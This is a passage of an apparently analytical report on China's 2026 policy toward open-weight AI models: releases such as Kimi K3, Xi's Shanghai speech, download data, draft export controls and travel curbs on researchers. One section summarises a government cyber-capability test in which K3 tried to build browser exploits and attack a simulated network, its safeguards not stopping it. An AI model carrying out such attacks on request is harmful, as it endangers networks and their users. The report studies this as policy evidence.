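The government has supported open source in its policy documents since 2017, but the early wording is weak evidence of its views on model weights. Webster points out that the 2017 plan predates large language models and that its support for open source concerned open software development in general. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 are more relevant, because both promote open-source AI to other countries.

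Direct subsidies seem to have mattered less than the engineers trained at Chinese universities and the computing centres built with state support, though Meinhardt and colleagues found some local governments offering money to organisations that work with open-source communities. At least one company has since grown closer to the state. In July 2026 Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society described DeepSeek as partly state-owned and said its valuation depends on investors expecting state support. DeepSeek's recent releases may therefore be better evidence of what Beijing wants than R1 was.

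State media have also praised the releases. Three days after Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented such models as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries. The People's Daily article on K3.1 Pro appeared in late November, six weeks after the government proposed the export controls, so the proposal had not ended the official praise.

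Letting a company publish its weights shows more about Beijing's beliefs than official praise does, and K3 is the clearest case. Officials may not have given much thought to R1 before DeepSeek published it. But Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before uploading the weights, and in that time the model became world news. The Ministry of Commerce had already discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials had good reason to know about the upload and time to stop it, but they let it go ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a release.

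The Jamestown Foundation suggests that Beijing expected open weights to benefit China at home. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model on their own machines with secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they have. These benefits are real, but China could get most of them without giving the weights to foreigners, since DeepSeek could share the files privately with a ministry or Huawei. The benefits therefore better explain why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights than why it lets foreigners download them.

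The lab leaders Graylin met in Shanghai felt no pressure to close their models, even though the press was reporting planned restrictions. He offered three possible explanations: officials hadn't told the labs yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or they had something narrower in mind than a general closure. The first can't apply to the three companies that reportedly attended the ministry's meetings. The third best fits the October draft, which would set up automatic approval for open-source technologies, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The lab leaders also had a reason to sound relaxed to a foreign visitor, since Graylin found that much of their growth was coming from customers abroad.

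### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. Sheehan, who translated and annotated the speech, calls it Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. The first of Xi's four main points included a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

Sheehan thought this line restated existing policy, because the Global AI Governance Initiative had contained a very similar one in 2023. He had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed, since open models are the best thing China has to offer the countries Xi was addressing. He also warned that "openness" in Chinese diplomacy often refers to trade and investment rather than open-source software.

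Xi's second point was that AI must be "secure and controllable". In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and said AI must always remain under human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan took as a dig at the United States. That statement would be awkward for Beijing if it later restricted Chinese models on security grounds.

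Near the end of his speech, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Sheehan's more literal translation, the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve these measures. This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum on the speech. But neither she nor Sheehan is sure what he meant. Chinese officials use the phrase for AI that escapes human control, but also for industrial systems that malfunction and for the state losing control of a technology.

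Kristy Loke drew a bolder conclusion in the Asia Society's report on the conference. She considers openness a long-term commitment central to all four points, and argues that Beijing implicitly rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. If she is right, the speech would be close to direct evidence for the infrastructure view. But Xi mentioned open source only once, before an audience he wanted to win over, and Loke says that the commitment doesn't depend on open weights. Beijing could honour it by training foreign engineers and selling cheap access while keeping its best weights at home. Sheehan's reading seems safer.

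### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. Sheehan thinks the training promise means 5,000 people, which could be very modest. He expects less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, because government revenue is shrinking.

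Open models make WAICO more attractive. The Jamestown Foundation compares the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing founded to lend to developing countries, but notes that borrowers had to wait for loans, whereas anyone can already download the models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without such impressive models, Beijing's bid to lead on global AI rules would attract little support.

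Some Chinese scholars say openly what China gets in return. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Kendra Schaefer told the DigiChina forum that open models give China a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on its technology, though she wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO was gaining traction.

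A sudden ban on open releases would embarrass Beijing now that it has made this offer. But a government would want influence over other countries' technology whether or not it thought AI was decisive, so WAICO is only weak evidence about which view is correct.

### How widely people use the models

The best measurements come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and have pulled further ahead since.

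| Origin of model | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Developers also build on Chinese models more than on any others. By February 2026, 70% of new adapted models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese one. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year. That share is lower than one might expect from Lambert and Brand's totals, partly because about half of the site's downloads are of models with no clear national origin.

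Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated program that fetches the same file every night is counted each time, and a company that serves a model to millions of customers may have downloaded it only once. Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by the most-used open models there rose from under 3% to more than 70% in 14 months.

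Most of the downloads are of small models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total, and its smallest models are the most popular. About three-quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop and are at most 1/280 the size of Kimi K3.

Beijing could therefore stop companies from publishing their best models and still keep most of the downloads. This makes the worldwide spread of small Qwen models a weaker reason for letting Moonshot publish K3 than it appears from the headline figures. Beijing would, however, lose prestige and some of the heavy users on OpenRouter, who favour large models such as DeepSeek's.

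### The danger officials accepted

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The 32% score for K3 mentioned earlier came from a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the code that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

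The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. A complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access, although their simulation had no defenders trying to stop it. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so K3 would have been more likely than those models to help a member of the public with such an attack.

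Publishing the weights therefore carried a real but limited risk. It didn't give the US government any new capability, since American companies already had much better models for hacking. A senior engineer at Z.ai made this point to the Jamestown Foundation and added that most other people don't have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. Criminals with modest resources probably gained more. The assessment doesn't show what Chinese officials knew or how they weighed it, but its results make their decision look like an ordinary judgment about risk. Beijing could have made that judgment whether it believed AI would be decisive or saw it as infrastructure.

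### What could end the policy

Webster infers from the continuing releases that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable, and asks what would change their minds. He thinks it is unlikely to be the possibility that dissidents might use open models against the Party, which people often raise. His reasons are that the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware and that anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance.

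Hacking worries him more. He asks whether officials would accept the open release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software. But he argues that even such a model is dangerous only when someone has the skill, computing power and motive to use it against China, and foreign governments with all three can already attack Chinese systems by other means. So he doesn't expect officials to ban open releases because a model reaches a particular test score.

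A demonstration that an open model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm the leadership. But officials might decide it was enough to make developers remove dangerous material from the training data or train their models to refuse requests for such help.

Finally, Webster argues that Beijing would get a warning because Chinese models trail American ones. If advanced AI causes some new kind of disaster, it will probably happen first with an American model, and Beijing could then block Chinese releases of similar strength. Webster puts the gap at roughly six months, so Chinese officials may believe they have about that long to react. That time shrinks as Chinese companies catch up. Officials would also have to recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it, and CNAS (2026) points out that nobody has reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

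Writers at Lawfare are more confident than Webster that controls are coming. They expect criminals to use very capable open models for all sorts of hacking, some of which will embarrass the Party, and they think the Party will not tolerate that political risk.

Companies might also stop publishing their weights without any order from Beijing. Schaefer notes that bigger models cost more to train, so companies are more tempted to keep them closed and charge for access. If Moonshot closed its next model after raising money and securing more chips, that would be poor evidence that the leadership had changed its mind about AI.

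### Would Beijing give away something it thought decisive?

Chinese leaders could believe that the most advanced AI will decide the balance of power and still let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, which was some months behind the most advanced models. Letting Moonshot publish it would make no sense if they thought K3 itself would be decisive, but they could expect the models of 2030 to be decisive and still regard those of 2026 as useful advertising.

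Beijing might even let companies publish their model weights to slow down the American companies that lead in AI. Webster notes that cheap, capable open models threaten the business of American companies that charge high prices. In September DeepSeek was charging $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak times (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Because the weights are free, other companies can compete to offer the same model for less.

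Suppose an American developer takes in $50 billion a year, spends $30 billion running its models and puts the remaining $20 billion into training new ones (these figures are invented). If open competitors force it to cut prices by 20% and it sells no more than before, its revenue falls to $40 billion and its training budget falls by half, to $10 billion. In practice, lower prices would attract more customers, and investors might cover the shortfall. Webster says Beijing might welcome the threat to American companies, but doesn't claim to have found a plan. Still, the possibility is one more reason to treat the releases alone as weak evidence against the decisive view.

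The methods that companies publish with their models are stronger evidence than the weights, because weights go out of date within months, while a good method can help a rival build its next model. Moonshot released a technical report on K3 and key parts of the infrastructure it had used for training, according to Xinhua. DeepSeek published a report on V4.1 Flash, whose new design needs a quarter as much of one expensive type of memory as the previous generation.

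The rival in this case has far more chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, so an American developer could apply the same savings on a much larger scale. A government that expected a decisive contest should have worried about this even while China was behind. The earlier example of a follower short of chips assumed that a government with the decisive view would allow open weights 60% of the time, which lowered the probability of that view to 40%. If such a government would let companies publish both their weights and their training methods only 40% of the time, the probability falls to 31%.

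That is a moderate shift, but it could be too large because American laboratories may already have known most of these methods. Officials who approve of open source in general also may not have thought about the difference between publishing weights and publishing methods.

Webster also questions why people expected Beijing to ban open releases in the first place. He compares those who ask why it hasn't to the American scholars who kept asking why China hadn't become a democracy as it grew richer. The expectation may reflect foreign theories of the Party more than the Party itself. A ban would be reasonable to expect from a government that was ahead in AI and thought the technology was decisive, but no Chinese company has yet had a model to publish that was clearly better than the American ones.

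## The 2026 draft export controls on frontier models

In June and early July 2026, while Chinese companies were still publishing their best models, the Ministry of Commerce asked some of them how to keep China's most advanced AI from going abroad. By October it had drafted export controls, some with thresholds close to the frontier. The draft gives officials legal authority over frontier models that they didn't have before, but so far it has hardly limited what companies can publish.

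### From private meetings to a public draft

Reuters' account of the meetings, carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the NDRC took part. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including unreleased ones. One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and two sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

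OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups. The ministry had talked to the companies about limiting foreign downloads of their weights and the transfer of key training data overseas, while still letting foreign customers use the models as a service. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned regulators against tighter controls. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) treats the matter as undecided.

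Some Chinese legal scholars had already proposed stricter rules at a roundtable in May, with three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would either stay unpublished or be available only inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. FDD describes a similar tiered scheme as part of the ministry's own proposals, but Reuters attributes the tiers to the scholars and says it could not learn how the ministry's restrictions would work.

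Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Kimi K3 therefore can't have prompted it, since Moonshot announced that model in mid-July. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the account that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

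### The alarm over Mythos

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. Zhou sells security products to the Chinese government and gains from such alarm, but state media expressed similar concerns.

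China couldn't buy access to Mythos. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, a related model for the general public. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government later lifted its controls on Fable, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. American agencies might use Mythos against Chinese networks, and Chinese officials couldn't use it to look for flaws in those networks first.

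Export controls on Chinese models would not reduce that danger. Fear of Mythos explains much better why Beijing would want a Chinese equivalent than why it would restrict exports. The connection is probably that officials had seen what such a model could do and didn't want a Chinese one to reach criminals or hostile governments. FDD wrote in July that Z.ai had already released products with similar capabilities, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did far worse than the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests that month.

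The alarm is evidence against the simplest form of the infrastructure view, since officials who saw AI only as a tool for factories and hospitals would have been less worried. But the officials who raised the alarm were worried about a particular kind of weapon, and a government can fear a rival's new weapon without thinking it decisive.

### What the draft covers

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. They wrote that they had approval to consult the public, which implies that someone above them agreed, but they didn't say who.

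The catalogue bans exports of prohibited technologies and requires a licence for restricted ones. The Ministry of Commerce explained in July 2025, when it added the battery technologies, that companies can export other technologies freely if they register the contract. Of the 40 new entries, 14 are prohibited and 26 are restricted, according to the ministry's published answers to reporters (2026).

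The numerical limits are in an annex. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) describes them in detail in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the magazine South Reviews. The table combines Rong's account with the ministry's answers.

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
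| Large models | None based on size or ability alone | Core technology of any model that meets one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performing agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above certain numerical limits |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips and clusters | None, on Rong's account | Designs for advanced AI and memory chips; technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

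"Core" and "important" data are categories in Chinese data-security law, and core data is the more sensitive. A small model could therefore be prohibited because of its training data, while a very large one trained on ordinary text would only be restricted.

A large model is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
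- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A model can meet one test but not another. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter test counts all the parameters, but training compute depends mainly on those active for each token. A Chinese company short of chips could therefore build a 3-trillion-parameter model using far less than 10^26 FLOP. The two fixed thresholds will also cover more and more ordinary models as the field grows, unless officials raise them. The top-ten test adjusts automatically as the frontier advances, although Rong doesn't say whose ranking officials would use. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the list.

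The thresholds for restricting agents are easier to meet. An agent is restricted if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the subtasks. If each subtask succeeded 90% of the time independently of the others, the agent would finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). An agent is also restricted if it can work with at least 60 others at once or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, again with minimum scores. Rong thinks office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could be covered. If officials had wanted to guard only the frontier, they would have set these thresholds higher.

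Another category covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. The criteria include responding within 200 milliseconds and beating 90% of people at standard games. Rong reads this as aimed at military uses, but it could also cover the software that Tencent and NetEase have built to play video games.

It is unclear how the cyber entries apply to general-purpose models. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, but it tried to write working attacks when the British and American testers asked it to. In its answers, the ministry didn't explain whether such a model contains prohibited technology for generating malicious code. If officials decided that it did, they could block its release, since licences are available only for restricted technology. Officials said they were worried about attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, and about "non-state actors or malicious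 entities" getting hold of the tools. Those concerns could justify either a narrow ban on specialised software or a much broader one.

### Selling access and moving the technology

Companies can still sell access to even their strongest models. The ministry told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a German bank sends questions to Alibaba's servers through an API, the model stays where it is and no export takes place. The ministry also excludes apps, websites, online software and lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device.

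If Alibaba installed a restricted model on the bank's servers in Frankfurt, it would be exporting technology and would need a licence. If it ran the model abroad in its own cloud, the ministry says simplified measures such as automatic licensing could apply, because the risk is easier to control. Officials evidently care much more about who ends up holding the technology than about who uses it. Similarly, Rong says Huawei could sell finished processors abroad but couldn't freely sell the designs.

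One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register the export first on the Ministry of Commerce's website, and the rule lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to:

- selling ownership of a technology to a foreign buyer;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- changes that put a technology's owner or controller in foreign hands;
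- any other case in which the ministry tells a company to register.

Exporters must report the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. They decide for themselves whether the rule covers them, and they must include deals already under way. The ministry said it wanted to learn the demand for such exports and to prevent risks. The rule would have given it early notice of a deal like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.

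### What happens to open weights

Two provisions protect open models. Announcement No. 48 excludes AI technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers. The ministry also told reporters that it would use automatic licensing and similar measures for technology that a company is about to open-source, so that companies would generally get a licence as soon as they applied (基本实现"即报即出").

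DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates how the provisions work together. Rong gives its size, rank and licence, but not its training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If V4 Pro had 50 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 35 trillion tokens (both assumptions), its training compute would be about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

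| Question | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute? | About 10^25 on the assumed figures | Probably not |
| At least 2 trillion parameters? | 1.6 trillion | No |
| Among the global top ten? | Yes, according to Rong | Yes, so restricted |
| Already public? | Full weights on Hugging Face, with a licence that allows almost any use | Yes, so exempt |

V4 Pro would be restricted because of its rank alone, but it is exempt because anyone can already download its weights. The rank therefore doesn't affect the outcome, though it is debatable, because CAISI's testers placed the model well behind the frontier and a list with every recent version of the leading American models might not include it.

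The exemption covers only what DeepSeek has published. If DeepSeek sold unpublished training software to a foreign company, the sale could still need a licence. The exemption also wouldn't cover the weights of a successor to V4 Pro until DeepSeek uploaded them. If the successor met any of the three tests, DeepSeek would have to get the automatic licence before the upload.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects their published versions to be exempt from the controls in the same way. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Baidu could still sell access to the model from China.

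The registration rule already applies to new releases, as the October registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax showed. Yuyuan Tantian, which reported them, didn't name the models. Some coverage, including *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), called the registrations approvals, but Announcement No. 48 requires registration and doesn't mention permission. The two cases show that companies can get through the process within days, but not that officials tested the models and judged them safe to publish.

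The draft is much less restrictive of open weights than the July reports suggested. The Financial Times reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign downloads, but the draft proposes near-automatic licences for the releases that make downloads possible. The companies' objections may have changed officials' minds, and Xi's call in July to encourage open source would have made a ban harder to defend. The unnamed sources may also have described one option among several. Announcement No. 48 also omits the other two ideas from the July meetings, the national security offence and the limits on investors.

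Still, the new arrangement moves the final decision on a release from the developer to officials. Moonshot needed no export licence to upload K3. Once the catalogue takes effect, the developer of a similar model will need one, and officials could stop issuing licences automatically if a release worried them. That would be easier than creating a new control in the short time between a model's announcement and its upload.

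### Since the comment period closed

The public could send comments until 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the numerical limits are still proposals and the registration rule is still in force. The lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian were waiting for clearer instructions on how companies should comply.

The previous big revision was slow. According to *因时而变*, by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024), the ministry published a draft at the end of 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. After hearing from industry, it deleted more entries and narrowed or clarified several new ones on frontier technologies. The final catalogue had 134 entries, down from 164 in the 2020 version. Han Kun thought the changes would help companies in AI, solar power and biomedicine expand abroad, though makers of high-performance drones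 faced tighter limits.

A similar pace would put the final AI controls in late 2027, and the entries might shrink again before then. The agent limits seem most likely to change, because so many ordinary products could meet them. But officials consulted the leading companies before publishing this draft, so they may already have made most of the concessions they intend to make.

### Solar panels, gene therapy and frontier models

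The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country. It might well say this whatever its purpose, but the draft also covers biomedicine and solar technology, which gives the description some support. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes what the draft covers in those two fields.

| Field | New entries | Examples of what the draft prohibits | What companies could still do |
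|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | Technology for generating malicious code | Sell access abroad; publish weights with a near-automatic licence |
| Solar power | 12 | Technology for making perovskite and tandem modules, two newer designs | Sell finished panels |
| Biomedicine | 5 | Genetic modification of pathogens; sale of ownership of gene-therapy platforms | License the platforms to foreign companies |

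In all three fields, Chinese companies can sell what they make but can't freely sell the knowledge of how to make it. Each field has exceptions, and solar power seems to have the fewest. The draft covers some solar manufacturing equipment as well as know-how, and Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation (2026) describes no solar equivalent of the automatic licences for open-source AI.

Officials also justified the solar entries on national security grounds, citing the use of solar technology in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. Since they make that argument even for polysilicon factories, which produce the raw material of most solar cells, making it for AI doesn't show that they think AI will decide the balance of power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who give a more mundane reason for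 the controls: China used to import most of its advanced technology but now exports it too, so it has to update its rules.

The comparison has limits, though. When China restricted battery technology in 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interpreted the decision as a sign that Beijing was confident of leading the world. China also dominates solar manufacturing. But it doesn't lead in frontier AI, so officials can't be protecting an overall lead there. A model could be restricted even if it ranked tenth in the world, behind several American ones.

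The draft controls may be meant to protect a specific skill. Chinese companies are very good at getting strong results from few chips, and a foreign buyer could acquire that skill by buying a start-up. The registration rule covers sales, licences and changes of control, which suits a government worried about acquisitions. According to the Financial Times, addressing that concern was one of the ministry's aims in July. Rong suggests that China also wants a control list to give it a bargaining position in talks on AI governance. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, so Chinese officials may have wanted some restrictions of their own to trade.

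Defenders of the decisive view can point to the top-ten test for large models, which depends on a model's place in a world ranking. One would expect such a test from a government that cared about China's position in a race. The solar entries also have thresholds, such as polysilicon plants with lines that can produce 30,000 tonnes a year, but those describe large modern factories, and none depends on a world ranking.

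The 10^26 figure is less revealing, because China could have taken it from the AI export rules that the US government published in January 2025. Those rules applied the same threshold to closed models and exempted published weights, but the government withdrew them before companies had to comply. The Ministry of Commerce says it drew on international practice, but Yuyuan Tantian says China is taking a different path from the US, whose approach it says rests on the idea that whoever has the most advanced AI gains an advantage in making the rules. A state-affiliated account trying to reassure foreign customers would probably write that whether or not it was true.

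Invented numbers can illustrate how to combine the evidence from the thresholds and the treatment of open models. Suppose that a government that saw AI as decisive would propose controls on frontier models 70% of the time, and one that saw it as infrastructure would do so 35% of the time. The proposal alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the probability that Beijing sees AI as decisive from 50% to 67%. But suppose that, having proposed controls, the first government would let open releases through almost automatically only 30% of the time, and the second 75% of the time. The combined likelihood ratio would be 0.8, which would lower the probability from the original 50% to 44%.

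A reader who has already counted the open releases as evidence shouldn't apply all of that reduction, because the near-automatic licences mostly continue the same policy. For that reader, the draft would be slight evidence in favour of the decisive view, mainly because of the top-ten test.

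## Travel restrictions on researchers and the blocked sale of Manus

The draft export controls would let Chinese companies keep publishing models with little delay. Officials have been stricter about the people who build the models. Since 2025 they have reportedly told some AI experts to ask permission before going abroad. In April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had already left China.

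The evidence for these measures varies in quality, so the table separates laws and orders the government has published, statements by named organisations, and press reports based on anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Officials advise AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States | Anonymous report |
| 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Anonymous report |
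| 8 January 2026 | MOFCOM says it will assess Meta's purchase of Manus | Named source |
| March 2026 | Officials bar Manus co-founders from leaving China | Anonymous report |
| 24 April 2026 | NDRC has told AI companies to refuse American capital unless it approves | Anonymous report |
| 27 April 2026 | NDRC prohibits the Manus purchase | Published order |
| 26 May 2026 | Some AI experts at private companies need approval to travel | Anonymous report |
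| 1 July 2026 | Rules on overseas investment take effect | Published law |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus says it is separating from Meta | Named source |
| 15 September 2026 | New exit and entry rules take effect | Published law |
| 28 September 2026 | Some experts' spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous report |

Everything in the table about researchers' ordinary travel comes from anonymous reports. The published measures deal with takeovers, overseas investment and people who break particular rules.

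### From advice to prior approval

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but had not banned them from going. According to other reports, DeepSeek employees handed in their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, but in December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues were already citing reports of travel restrictions on the company's executives.

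*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 26 May carried by ThePrint, described a stricter system. Some private-sector engineers had long needed to report foreign trips, but often not to get approval for them. Now government agencies were requiring certain founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The industry ministry and the two companies didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

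These reports are fairly credible, because they describe a gradual tightening over more than a year and the state has long treated other groups the same way. But they don't show whether the number of people who need approval is closer to, say, 50, which would suggest that officials are guarding a few people with unusual secrets, or 5,000, which would suggest that they are managing a whole profession.

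### What the September rules allow

The State Council published its new exit and entry rules on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September. Asia Times (2026) described them as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. Most of the rules' 19 articles cover other matters, such as safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents. One sentence in Article 4 matters most for AI, because it gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table summarises these grounds from the bilingual text of the regulation (State Council, 2026).

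| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
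| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another central government department | No set period |

Authorities that impose a travel ban must normally tell the person in writing the facts and legal basis for it and how to challenge it. They can skip this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI engineer suspected of leaking technology could easily fall under that exception.

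Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, stress that officials can use the technology ground only against someone who has broken a rule, so merely working in AI or at DeepSeek isn't enough. The new rules therefore don't explain the approval system that Bloomberg described, which covers people who have broken no rule.

Officials already had a broader power. Song and Guan point to Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, which lets central government departments stop people who may endanger national security and interests from leaving China. Officials evidently didn't need the new Article 4 to ban Manus's chief executive from leaving, since they reportedly did so in March, six months before it took effect. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, sees Article 4 as a clear legal basis for such bans.

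Article 4 ties an engineer's freedom to travel to the technology export rules. If officials add AI to the export catalogue, as Announcement No. 48 proposes, more engineers could break those rules. For example, an Alibaba engineer might interview by video for a job in California and explain how the company links 10,000 chips into a cluster. If that technique were restricted, the explanation might count as an unlicensed export, and MOFCOM could then stop the engineer from leaving. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad.

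It is unclear how strictly officials will apply the rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the security grounds were vague and that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how Beijing uses them (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Kyodo noted that the rules also cover Chinese employees of foreign companies. Taiwan's government warned that its technology workers could be at risk because Beijing regards them as Chinese citizens.

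### Spouses and children

On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the approval requirement to some families. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips, according to a summary of the story by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Bloomberg said the requirement was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all the affected experts. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several people about the requirement, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. News sites in several countries repeated the story, but they all relied on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm it.

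Newtalk later reported that the stated aim was to prevent leaks through relatives. Outsiders suspected that officials also wanted to stop whole families from fleeing. The outsiders' explanation seems more likely, because an engineer's spouse seldom knows how to train a frontier model, and an engineer whose children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come home after a conference in Singapore. If this is right, officials are worried about losing the experts as well as their secrets.

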